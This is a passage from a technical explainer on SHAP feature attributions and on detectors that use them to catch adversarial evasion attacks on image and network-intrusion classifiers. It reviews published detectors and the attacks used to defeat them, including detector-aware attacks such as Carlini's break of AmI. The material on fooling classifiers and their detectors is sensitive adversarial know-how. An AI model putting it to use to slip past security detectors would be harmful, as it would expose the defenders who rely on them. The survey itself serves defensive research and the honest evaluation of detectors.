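# Perturbation-resistant SHAP variants as a defence against evasion attacks on explanation-based detectors

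## What are SHAP values, evasion attacks and explanation-based detectors?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It gives each input feature, such as a word in an email or a field in a network log, a number for how much that feature raised or lowered the output. The list of these numbers is called an attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP as a framework that unifies six earlier explanation methods. People mostly use SHAP to understand or debug their models.

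Some security systems use feature attributions, such as SHAP values, to detect evasion attacks. Suppose an attacker alters a malicious file slightly so that a classifier labels it harmless. The file may look normal while the attributions for the wrong label do not, for instance because they give high weight to features that rarely matter in harmless files. An explanation-based detector checks attributions for such anomalies. However, attributions can change a lot when the input barely changes, and an attacker can exploit that.

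"Perturbation-resistant SHAP" is a loose name for a family of methods, rather than a single algorithm, that try to protect explanation-based detectors from evasion attacks. Some change how SHAP removes features from the input, some average attributions over many altered copies of the input, some change how the model learns, and some use the votes of an ensemble, which combines many predictions into one.

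### The Shapley value

The formula under SHAP dates from 1953 and comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley wanted a fair way to divide a payoff that several players had earned together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day. In machine learning the players are the d input features, which together form the set N. A coalition S is any subset of them, treated as present while the rest count as missing. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Feature i then receives

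φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The right-hand bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i, meaning how much the output changes when i joins a coalition S that lacked it. The left-hand bracket, which contains the factorials, is the weight of S. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, interpret this weight as a probability. If the features arrive one at a time in random order, the weight of S is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three features, i arrives first with probability 1/3, last with probability 1/3, and just after one particular other feature with probability 1/6. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when i arrives, over all possible orders.

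A malware classifier with two features might give a "malicious" score of 0.1 when neither feature is present, 0.5 with feature 1 alone, 0.3 with feature 2 alone, and 0.9 with both.

- Feature 1 adds 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if it arrives first and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 if it arrives second. Its SHAP value is the average, 0.5.
- Feature 2 adds 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 if it arrives first and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if it arrives second. Its SHAP value is 0.3.

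Each feature adds 0.2 more when the other is already present. This extra 0.2 comes from the two features together, so the formula splits it evenly between them.

The two values add up to 0.8, which is 0.9 − 0.1. This is no accident of the numbers. In any order of arrival the successive changes have to carry the output from its starting point to its end point, so for every model

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = v(N) − v(∅)

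Game theorists call this rule efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. It matters for security because, in the most common versions of SHAP, the starting value v(∅) is the same for every input, so the total of the attributions changes by exactly as much as the output. An attacker who lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3 also lowers the total by 0.6, but can still choose how to spread that change among the features.

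Efficiency is one of four conditions that together uniquely determine the Shapley value. The others are that interchangeable features get equal shares, that a feature which never changes the output gets zero, and that adding two value functions adds their attributions. Lundberg and Lee proved a similar uniqueness result for additive explanations. None of these conditions requires nearly identical inputs to receive nearly identical attributions. Sarpong and Commey list that kind of stability as a separate axiom.

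### What counts as a missing feature

The formula requires v(S) for every coalition, but most models cannot run with missing inputs. SHAP implementations usually fill in the missing values using one of three rules.

The baseline rule copies the missing values from one fixed reference input, such as all zeros or the average of the data. It is easy to compute, but the choice of reference is somewhat arbitrary and can change the SHAP values substantially. Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets a value of 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), feature 1 gets 0 and feature 2 gets 1, even though the model and its prediction are the same.

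The marginal rule takes the missing values from rows of real data, chosen at random without regard to the values of the features that are present, and averages the model's output over many draws. This removes the dependence on a single reference, but it also produces combinations of values that could never occur, such as a person with a low weight and a very high body mass index.

The conditional rule draws the missing values only from cases that match the present ones, so the filled-in inputs stay realistic. The distribution of those values is much harder to estimate because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a dataset may contain almost nobody who is exactly 5.879 feet tall. In practice, one has to fit another model to supply plausible values. The conditional rule also spreads credit among correlated features. In one mortality model that did not directly use body mass index, conditional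 SHAP values ranked it as important because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure.

According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), practitioners commonly use the baseline and marginal rules because they are simple to estimate, while some researchers consider the conditional rule more informative. In the original SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, then assumed independent features to make the calculation practical, which amounts to using the marginal rule. A prediction's SHAP values therefore depend on the rule used, and a claim that SHAP is or is not robust means little unless it specifies the rule.

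Exact calculation takes a value for each of the 2^d coalitions, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond 20 features. Three estimators do most of the work in practice:

- KernelSHAP estimates marginal Shapley values for any model. It queries the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients are the attributions. Two runs on the same input can differ slightly, because the sample differs.
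- TreeSHAP handles ensembles of decision trees, and does so quickly and without sampling noise. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) defines its values by conditional expectations. In the current SHAP library, TreeSHAP follows the marginal rule if the user supplies background data, and otherwise approximates the conditional rule from counts of training examples stored in the trees.
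- DeepExplainer, the library's version of Deep SHAP, approximates marginal Shapley values for neural networks by passing contributions backwards through the layers.

Sources disagree about how accurate Deep SHAP, the neural-network approximation, is. Sarpong and Commey call it exact for networks built from linear layers and ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero), given a single baseline. Chen and colleagues list it as biased. A one-unit network shows that Chen and colleagues are right. Let the output be max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the input (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, but Deep SHAP's backward pass gives 4/3 and 2/3. Both pairs add up to 2, so checking the sum would not reveal the error.

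The units of SHAP values can also cause confusion. For a classifier built with XGBoost, a popular tree library, the SHAP library by default explains the log-odds, not the probability, and the sum rule holds on the log-odds scale.

### Evasion attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. NIST (2025) defines an evasion attack as one in which the attacker alters inputs to a trained model in use, often only minimally, so that the model gives them a label of the attacker's choosing. These altered inputs, called adversarial examples, still resemble the originals. An attack that corrupts the training data is called poisoning. NIST (2026), a draft successor released on November 9 and open for comment until December 18, concentrates on attacks against agentic systems.

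How small is "minimal"? Write δ for the difference between the altered input and the original. Researchers measure it in three main ways:

- the number of features changed, written ℓ0
- the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ℓ2
- the largest change to any single feature, written ℓ∞

For δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4) these come to 2, 0.5 and 0.4. The measures suit different attacks. Swapping one word in an email changes a single feature, perhaps completely, whereas a faint tint over a photograph changes every pixel slightly. A defence that works against one of these attacks may fail against the other, so anyone claiming robustness has to state both the measure and the limit.

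In security work, attackers are often constrained more by the need to keep an input valid than by the size of the change. An altered program must still run, and altered network traffic must still be valid. NIST cites two studies in which attack methods borrowed from continuous domains such as images produced inputs that could not exist in the real system.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and training data, and can compute which small change to the input moves the output fastest. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge, but may be able to submit inputs and see the scores, or only the labels. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so keeping the model secret protects it less than one might expect. An attacker can also build a substitute model,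 attack that, and try the result on the real target. Gray-box attackers fall between the two extremes and might know the architecture but not the parameters.

An attacker may know everything about the classifier without knowing that its explanations are being checked. NIST's white-box category also includes attacks that use knowledge of the defences, which it calls adaptive attacks. For explanation-based detectors, it is useful to distinguish knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the detector, because a detector can perform well against a white-box attack on the classifier alone but fail against a detector-aware attacker, who also tries to pass the explanation check.

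Real attackers often use cruder methods than either of these. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector that had marked 4,600 web pages as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimization.

### The detector and its attackers

An explanation-based detector adds two stages to an ordinary classifier f. After f assigns a label to the input x, an explainer computes an attribution φ for that output, using SHAP or a similar method. A detector D then uses φ to classify x as clean or tampered with. D may be a second classifier trained on attributions of clean and attacked inputs, as in detectors built on SHAP, or a simple test of how far φ lies from what is normal for that label.

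The attacker usually controls only the input x. To succeed, a single altered input x′ must both cause the classifier f to assign the wrong label and produce an attribution φ(f, x′) that the detector D does not flag. The defender hopes that changes which fool the classifier also alter the attribution in ways D can detect.

Attacks in this setting have three different aims, and much of the literature on "robust explanations" concerns only one of them.

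| Attacker's aim | Label | Attribution | Consequence for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the explanation only (prediction-preserving attack) | Stays the same | Changes | No evasion, but a possible false alarm |
| Change the label only (explanation-preserving attack) | Becomes wrong | Still looks ordinary | The tampered input passes |
| Change both | Becomes wrong | Changes visibly | The detector has something to catch |

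The prediction-preserving attack has received the most study. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) credits one version to Ghorbani and colleagues. In this version, the attacker repeatedly nudges the input in whichever direction changes the explanation most, while keeping the total change to the input small and the predicted class fixed. The victim is whoever relies on the explanation, such as a doctor looking at a heat map. A plain evasion attack usually falls in the bottom row of the table, since an attacker who ignores the explanation has no reason to keep it looking normal.

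Explanation-preserving attacks are the most dangerous to explanation-based detectors. In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) describe an attacker who replaces a few words in a sentence so that the classifier gets it wrong, while the replaced words keep a low relevance in the attribution. Anyone inspecting the explanation would look at the wrong words. Wang and Jia define the attack as one that retains the original explanation, but to evade a detector, the attacker only has to keep the attribution within the range the detector accepts. Baniecki and Biecek list similar cases under backdoor attacks, where the attacker corrupts the model in advance and later sets off the effect with a trigger in the input. An evasion attacker has to fool a model that they haven't corrupted.

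A dishonest model owner poses a different problem from evasion, because the owner manipulates the model rather than an input. The owner of a biased lending model, for example, may want an auditor to see harmless explanations, and so builds or adjusts the model to change its attributions while keeping its predictions almost the same. The owner can exploit the marginal rule's hybrid inputs by making the model behave one way on realistic records and another way on the impossible ones that the explainer generates. The attribution then partly describes behaviour that no customer encounters. An owner who also supplies the background data can bias the sample. Because the attacker here controls the model and the victim is the auditor, a defence's success against a dishonest owner is not evidence that it works against evasion.

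Two questions remain about perturbation-resistant SHAP. The first is whether researchers can make attributions stable under small changes to the input. The second is whether doing so makes it harder to evade a detector that relies on those attributions. Stable attributions do not necessarily make evasion harder. As Wang and Jia note, theoretical work on robust attribution has largely dealt with prediction-preserving attacks, which are not evasion attacks because the predicted label stays the same.

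## How well do SHAP-based detectors catch attacks that ignore them?

Explanation-based detectors most easily catch an attacker who targets only the classifier and doesn't try to keep the attribution looking normal. Researchers have tested these detectors on images and network traffic, mostly against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

Most of the tests use one of four standard attack methods. These methods use the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the classifier's error fastest.

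- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient), which moves every feature up or down by the same amount ε. With ε = 0.1 and gradient signs (+, −, +), the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.7) becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.8).
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps. After each step it pulls the input back to within ε of the original.
- DeepFool treats the classifier as roughly linear near the input and steps towards the closest point where the label would change, repeating until it does.
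- The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The attacker can also choose how confident the classifier should be in the wrong answer.

### The first detectors, on images

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, introduced the use of SHAP values to detect adversarial examples. They theorized that an image classifier relies on both robust and fragile patterns. Robust patterns, such as the wheels and windows of a car, can't be removed by a small change. Fragile patterns predict the label well, but people don't notice them. An attacker who can make only small changes has to exploit the fragile patterns, so the classifier's label for a tampered image should depend on them more than its label for a clean image does.

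To test this, they computed SHAP values for the neurons in the classifier's penultimate layer, the last layer before the output, because those neurons respond to high-level features rather than single pixels. Each neuron gets one SHAP value per class, and together these values form the image's "signature". For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier had 64 such neurons, so each signature contained 640 numbers. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 128 neurons gave 1,280 numbers. They then trained a second neural network to distinguish the signatures of clean images from those of attacked ones, using about 30,000 examples for CIFAR-10 and 54,000 for MNIST.

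In one example, an attack made the classifier label a car as a cat. Signatures of clean cars had five distinctive rows. The altered car's signature kept two of them and gained part of a pattern typical of cats. Fidel and colleagues suggested that the two surviving rows were the robust car features, though they called this speculation.

Fidel and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Fidel and colleagues also removed one pairing of attack method and distance measure from the training data at a time, and tested the detector on that pairing. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST. However, the same method could still appear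 in training with a different distance measure, so the removed attack wasn't always very new to the detector. Fidel and colleagues tested only attacks that targeted the image classifier alone, and they left attacks on the detector to future work.

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used a simpler attribution called leave-one-out. It sets one pixel to a reference value such as zero, records how far the probability of the predicted class falls, and repeats this for every pixel. In Shapley terms, the drop in probability is a feature's marginal contribution when it is added last, under the baseline rule. Leave-one-out ignores every other order, so it needs one model run per feature instead of one per coalition.

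Yang and colleagues noticed that these scores spread out more in tampered images than in clean ones. They measured the spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They guessed that attacks push an image into a region where the classifier's output is unstable, so that single pixels matter more. The spread at the output layer worked poorly when the classifier's confidence in the wrong labels varied. The full method therefore adds the spread for neurons in the middle layers and combines these measurements with a logistic regression trained on clean and attacked examples.

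Its results against C&W depended heavily on the dataset and the classifier. ResNet and DenseNet are two image network designs, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten.

| Dataset and classifier | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 84% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967 | 33% | 70% | 92% |
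| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% | 66% | 88% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the AUC falls by less than 0.04, while the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate falls from 86% to 7%. AUC covers all thresholds, including ones that no one would use because they would flag half of all clean inputs. The AUC of 0.97 that Fidel and colleagues reported could therefore mean either good or poor detection at a usable threshold.

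Yang and colleagues also ran a harder test of unfamiliar attacks by training the detector on C&W alone. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet, it caught 72% of DeepFool images at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 21% of PGD images and 4% of FGSM images, with an AUC of 0.796 for FGSM. FGSM is the simplest of these attacks, so a detector that catches a sophisticated attack may still miss a simple one.

Attributions did improve on other detection methods of the time. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet, ML-LOO caught 86% of C&W images at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the best of three rivals caught 57%. When the attack varied its confidence, ML-LOO's AUC was 0.84 and the rivals' were between 0.62 and 0.65, but ML-LOO caught only 25% of those images at the same false-alarm rate. Yang and colleagues' attacks, too, targeted only the classifier.

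### Fingerprints of network traffic

Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, applied the idea to the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning networked devices such as sensors and home appliances. They used CIC-IoT2023, a public dataset of traffic from 105 devices, with both ordinary activity and 33 kinds of network attack. Each record, or flow, summarizes a stretch of traffic in 39 features, such as packet sizes, protocols and timings. Their detector works as follows:

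1. A neural network learns to label flows as benign or malicious.
2. DeepExplainer computes the SHAP values of a flow, with a sample of clean training flows as background data. The resulting vector z is the flow's "fingerprint".
3. An autoencoder learns from the fingerprints of clean flows only. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Training minimizes the average reconstruction error ‖z − ẑ‖², where ẑ is the rebuilt fingerprint.
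4. The 99th percentile of the errors on a separate set of clean flows becomes the threshold. Here it was 0.02.
5. The detector flags any new flow whose reconstruction error is above the threshold.

A "clean" flow here is one that no evasion attack has altered, though it can still be malicious. The autoencoder learns to rebuild familiar fingerprints well and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so it needs no examples of evasion attacks, unlike the detectors of 2019. It doesn't matter much that DeepExplainer's values approximate Shapley values, because the autoencoder only needs them to be consistent from one flow to the next.

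Sharma and colleagues compared this detector with an adversarially trained model, which learns from examples that an attack has altered. Each test used 10,000 clean and 10,000 altered flows.

| | Clean flows flagged | FGSM flows missed | PGD flows missed | DeepFool flows missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP fingerprints | 45 | 52 | 0 | 96 |
| Adversarially trained baseline | 265 | 1,023 | 790 | 3,351 |

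Under FGSM, accuracy was 0.9952 against 0.9356. Under DeepFool, the false-negative rate (the share of altered flows missed) was 0.0096 against 0.3351. The fingerprints often changed substantially. FGSM moved the time between packets from 33rd to 2nd in feature importance, while a feature called Number stayed first throughout.

These are the strongest figures for SHAP-based detection of altered network traffic among the work discussed here, but several details make them hard to interpret. The attacker has full access to the classifier and, again, tries only to change the classifier's label. Sharma and colleagues state that a norm limits the size of the change but don't give that limit, ε. They also don't report how often the altered flows fooled the classifier; their "attack success rate" is the share that the detector missed.

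The baseline is also unclear. The paper describes it in one place as trained on FGSM examples and in another as an autoencoder trained only on clean data. The feature importance table has identical values for FGSM and DeepFool for all 39 features. This is probably a copying error, since the detector missed different numbers of flows under the two attacks. It doesn't affect the detection counts, but it leaves no reliable evidence about how DeepFool changes the fingerprints.

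A more serious problem is that the clean test flows may all be malicious, because Sharma and colleagues define the detector's inputs as the fingerprints of malicious flows. By the sum rule, a flow's SHAP values add up to roughly the classifier's score minus a constant. A malicious flow that evades the classifier has an unusually low score for a malicious flow, so its fingerprint has an unusually low total, and the autoencoder might flag it for that reason alone. An ordinary benign flow would also have a low total. If all 10,000 clean test flows were malicious, the 45 false alarms don't show how often the detector would flag benign traffic, which makes up most of the traffic on a typical network.

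### Could the altered traffic exist?

Unlike an image with slightly different pixels, a flow with slightly different features may be impossible. Sharma and colleagues' features include the minimum, average and maximum packet size, as well as counts of packet flags. FGSM changes each of these separately, and nothing in its formula prevents a flag count of zero from becoming negative or the average packet size from rising above the maximum. Sharma and colleagues limited the size of the change but reported no check that the altered flows were possible.

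Such checks can make a large difference. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025), up to 80.3% of the adversarial flows were invalid, and FGSM and PGD were among the less suitable methods because they tend to modify every traffic attribute. Requiring valid flows reduced the classifiers' vulnerability by 52% to 99.8% for most attacks. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) explains that some flow features are fixed functions of others (the packet count constrains the bytes per packet, for example), so an attack that breaks these relationships describes impossible traffic. One remedy is to modify the traffic itself. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) distinguishes attacks on feature vectors from attacks that produce valid traffic, which an attacker can send.

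Impossible flows could inflate a detector's results because they are unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so odd SHAP values are expected. A simple rule that rejects any flow whose average packet size exceeds its maximum packet size might catch many of the same flows without SHAP, but Sharma and colleagues didn't compare their detector with such a rule. A real attacker can change fewer features, so would probably fool the classifier less often, but might also disturb the fingerprint less. The experiment doesn't show how many of these more limited attacks the detector would catch.

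### A weaker signal in recurrent networks

In *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) found that explanations were informative but did not cleanly separate the two groups. They studied a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a gated recurrent unit network (GRU), both recurrent neural networks, which are designed for sequences. Each network classified windows of five consecutive flows into ten types of traffic.

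The LSTM and GRU were both about 96% accurate on clean traffic. FGSM with ε = 0.1 reduced accuracy to 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU, and PGD with the same ε reduced it to 33% and 35%. As in the other studies, the attacks targeted only the classifier, and Maseno and colleagues list explanation-aware attackers as future work. They also altered feature vectors rather than real traffic, so the doubts about impossible flows apply here too.

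Their main measure was explanation drift, the average absolute difference between the SHAP values of an original input x and its altered version x′. With F features,

D(x) = (1/F) × Σ |φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′)|

They also measured how many of the most important features stayed the same. A simple rule flagged an input if its drift was high or this overlap was low. On 2,000 samples, the results were as follows:

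| | AUC | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.70 | 72% | 15% |
| GRU | 0.73 | 71% | 14% |

The drift scores of normal and adversarial inputs overlapped. In an earlier test on only 100 pairs of original and altered inputs, the adversarial scores clustered in the middle of the range while the normal scores extended below and above them, so a single cut-off on drift could not separate the groups. The rule's AUC was higher in that test than on the larger sample, at 0.82 for the LSTM and 0.75 for the GRU. A logistic regression with several measures of drift reached 0.88 and 0.87, but Maseno and colleagues reported no result for it on the larger sample.

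Even these figures don't describe a deployable detector, because calculating drift requires the original input and a defender receives only the altered one. Sharma and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each fingerprint with what is typical for clean flows.

In the small test, Maseno and colleagues altered every input and counted it as adversarial only if the classifier's prediction changed, so the "normal" group consisted of altered inputs that left the prediction unchanged. They appear to have labelled inputs the same way in the larger test. Accuracy is the average of the rates at which the rule handles each group correctly, weighted by group size, so we can calculate the size of the groups from the published rates. For the LSTM, the adversarial share is (0.8455 − 0.7995) / (0.8455 − 0.7209), or 37%. For the GRU, the same calculation gives 47%. These match the shares of inputs whose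 predictions FGSM changed. The rule therefore seems to have separated successful alterations from unsuccessful ones, and the 14–15% of "normal" inputs it wrongly flagged were probably altered too. Maseno and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for untouched traffic.

Some link between drift and successful evasion follows from the mathematics of SHAP. If the sum rule holds and the background data stay fixed, the absolute changes in the SHAP values must add up to at least the change in the classifier's score for that class. Drift is therefore at least |f(x) − f(x′)| / F. An attack that changes the score a lot must also change the explanation, but anyone with both versions of the input could see the change from the scores alone. A detector needs to find a sign of tampering in the altered input's explanation alone.

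### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

A threshold at the 99th percentile of clean scores flags about 1% of clean flows. On a network with a million clean flows a day, that makes about 10,000 false alarms. If 100 tampered flows arrived on the same day and the detector caught 99 of them, an analyst would have about 10,100 alarms to check, and about 1% of them would be real.

In general, if a share π of all flows has been tampered with, the detector catches a share r of those, and it flags a share α of clean flows, then

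share of alarms that are real = πr / [πr + (1 − π)α]

Sharma and colleagues altered half of the flows in their tests, so π was 0.5. Their false-alarm rate was 0.45%, below the 1% expected from the threshold, and more than 99% of the alarms were real. With 100 tampered flows among a million clean ones, the same detector would raise about 4,500 false alarms and only about 2% of its alarms would be real, which accuracy on a balanced test set does not show.

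The detector could still be useful as a first filter. In the example with 10,000 false alarms, tampered flows make up about 0.01% of all traffic but 1% of the flagged traffic, so a slower, more careful check would only need to examine about a hundredth of the flows. If each alarm goes to a person or blocks a connection, the false-alarm rate has to be much lower. For half of the alarms to be real, the threshold would have to be near the 99.99th percentile, and only one of the 10,000 clean flows used to set it would lie above that point.

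A higher threshold also lets more attacks through. In Yang and colleagues' worst case, reducing the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% cut the share of attacks caught from 88% to 7%. Sharma and colleagues report a high AUC, but they don't report a detection rate at any threshold near the 99.99th percentile.

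## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector?

A detector that catches almost every attack in a test may catch none from an attacker who knows how it works. Suppose that 1,000 small alterations to a malicious file would each make the classifier label it harmless, and that the detector flags 999 of them. The detector catches 99.9% of attempts by an attacker who ignores it and picks an alteration at random, but none by an attacker who can find the one alteration it misses.

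Under Kerckhoffs' principle, cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent knows everything about a system except a key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply this principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They allow a defender to keep a small secret, as long as it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input meets these conditions, but a fixed detection threshold probably doesn't, since an attacker who sees which inputs pass can estimate it.

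Carlini and colleagues call tests against attackers who do not know about the defence necessary but "of very limited utility". Researchers developed the standard attacks against older defences, so these attacks may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength. For example, a defence may spoil the gradients an attack uses without reducing the number of harmful inputs a different attack could find. Sharma and colleagues say the altered network flows in their test of SHAP fingerprints were designed to bypass the detector, but their attacks targeted only the classifier.

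Earlier detectors often failed against attackers who knew about them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested ten detectors and concluded that the properties people believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. The unusually spread-out attributions that Yang and colleagues measured could likewise be specific to particular attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) covers thirteen more recent defences. It accepts that some of the techniques may improve robustness, but argues that only a strong test against an informed attacker can establish this. Some researchers now run such tests themselves. *GraphRectify* (2026), which is about reusing detectors across different networks, includes attacks that try to fool the classifier and the detector together.

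There is also a mathematical reason to doubt very high detection rates. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers a system that correctly labels an original input and either flags or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. He proves that such a system yields a classifier that gives the right label for every altered version within ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

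1. Take an altered input and search all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the system doesn't flag.
2. Output the label of that input.

The search always succeeds because the original input is in range and the system doesn't flag it. Every input in range is also within ε of the original, so any of them that the system doesn't flag has the right label.

The search is usually too slow to run, so the proof doesn't rule out good detectors, but it can be used to check whether a claimed result is plausible. In 2021 the best classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, were about 79% accurate under changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value (without extra training data). A detector with 90% robustness at 8/255 would imply that a classifier with 90% robustness at 4/255 exists. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any that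 existed, and that other researchers had later broken many of those detectors.

### The dispute over AmI

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) introduced AmI, which detects altered photographs in face recognition, in their NeurIPS paper *Attacks Meet Interpretability*. AmI doesn't use SHAP values, but it relies on an explanation of which neurons matter. The researchers reasoned that a network should recognize people by visible features such as the eyes and nose. An attack leaves those features almost unchanged, so a wrong answer must depend on something else. In one of their examples, a network identified a slightly altered photo of the actress Isla Fisher as the actor A.J. Buckley.

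AmI first looks for "witness" neurons linked to each facial feature. A neuron is a witness for the nose if its value changes when another person's nose replaces the original, and stays nearly the same when the nose remains but the rest of the face changes. AmI then makes a copy of the network that strengthens the values of witness neurons and weakens those of other highly active neurons. It flags a photo if the original network and the copy give different identities.

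A setting called β controls the strengthening. The copy multiplies each witness neuron's value by

2.15 − e^(−z/β)

where z is the neuron's height above the minimum, in standard deviations. For z = 3, the multiplier is about 1.20 with β = 60 and 1.60 with β = 5, so a smaller β changes the network more. Tao and colleagues state that they used β = 60, chosen with 100 unaltered images.

Tao and colleagues reported that AmI caught 94% of altered photos on average across seven attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 9.91%. Feature squeezing, a method that simplifies an image and checks whether the model's answer changes, caught 55% with a false-alarm rate of 23%. They reported no test against an attacker who knew about AmI.

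Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced AmI's detection rate to 0% for untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong identity. AmI was therefore more likely to flag an ordinary photo than one of his successful attacks. The original paper gave no limit on the size of the changes, so Carlini used 0.01, the limit its authors gave him privately. He describes this as three times lower than in almost all earlier work.

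Carlini ignored AmI when making his images and kept trying until one passed, which took a median of 25 attempts. If each attempt had the same chance of passing, AmI flagged about 97% of them. A detector can therefore flag more than 90% of individual images and still fail every time against an attacker who can keep trying. Limiting the number of attempts would help only if the attacker had no copy of the system to practise on. Carlini expected an attack designed for AmI to be much more efficient, but he didn't build one.

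Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, tried to reproduce both sets of results. With β = 60, they couldn't match the original detection rates. To match them exactly, they had to choose a different β for nearly every attack. The patch and glasses attacks below add a visible pattern to the photo, and each has two versions with different target identities. BIM applies FGSM repeatedly.

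| Attack | Tao and colleagues' detection rate | Ma and colleagues' rate with β = 60 | β needed to match the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97%, 98% | 19%, 40% | 8, 8 |
| Glasses | 85%, 85% | 36%, 44% | 19, 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender doesn't know which attack is coming, so can't choose β to suit it.

Ma and colleagues reproduced Carlini's 0% detection rate with β = 60. When they changed β to 5, AmI caught all the images that had previously passed. They concluded that AmI is very sensitive to its settings but still effective against Carlini's attack. They also criticized Carlini for counting only images that fooled both the original network and the copy. That criticism is weak, because an attacker needs only one such image, and also counting false alarms could only make AmI look worse.

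The β = 5 result is also less reassuring than it sounds, because those images had been selected to pass a different version of the detector. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that if a defender changes a defence after testing it, the next test has to assume that the attacker knows the new version. Ma and colleagues didn't test the detector against such an attacker.

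In a follow-up, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) ran AmI with the new setting, β = 5, on 6,705 images produced with Carlini's code. AmI flagged all 1,320 images that fooled the face-recognition network, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the network still recognized correctly, so it barely distinguished between the two groups. All of these images had been altered, so 92% isn't the false-alarm rate for ordinary photos, which Ma and Ye don't report for this setting.

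Ma and Ye also found that results depended on the operating system and software library. For attacks on photos of the same four people, AmI caught none with the Caffe library on Linux and two with PyTorch on a Mac. They suggest that the two libraries' versions of the face-recognition network differ in accuracy.

Carlini's conclusion therefore holds for AmI as published, and his critics' reproduction supports it. The critics showed that a different setting can stop his images, but they did not show that any setting can do so with an acceptable number of false alarms.

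### PASA against an informed attacker

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, did test their detector against attackers who knew about it. PASA explains predictions with integrated gradients, which add up the classifier's gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. Like SHAP values, these attributions sum to the difference between the two outputs. PASA adds random noise to an input x to get x′, and measures two responses:

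- prediction sensitivity, ‖Z(x′) − Z(x)‖₁, where Z is the list of the classifier's raw scores for every class
- attribution sensitivity, ‖IG(x′) − IG(x)‖₁, where IG is the list of integrated gradients

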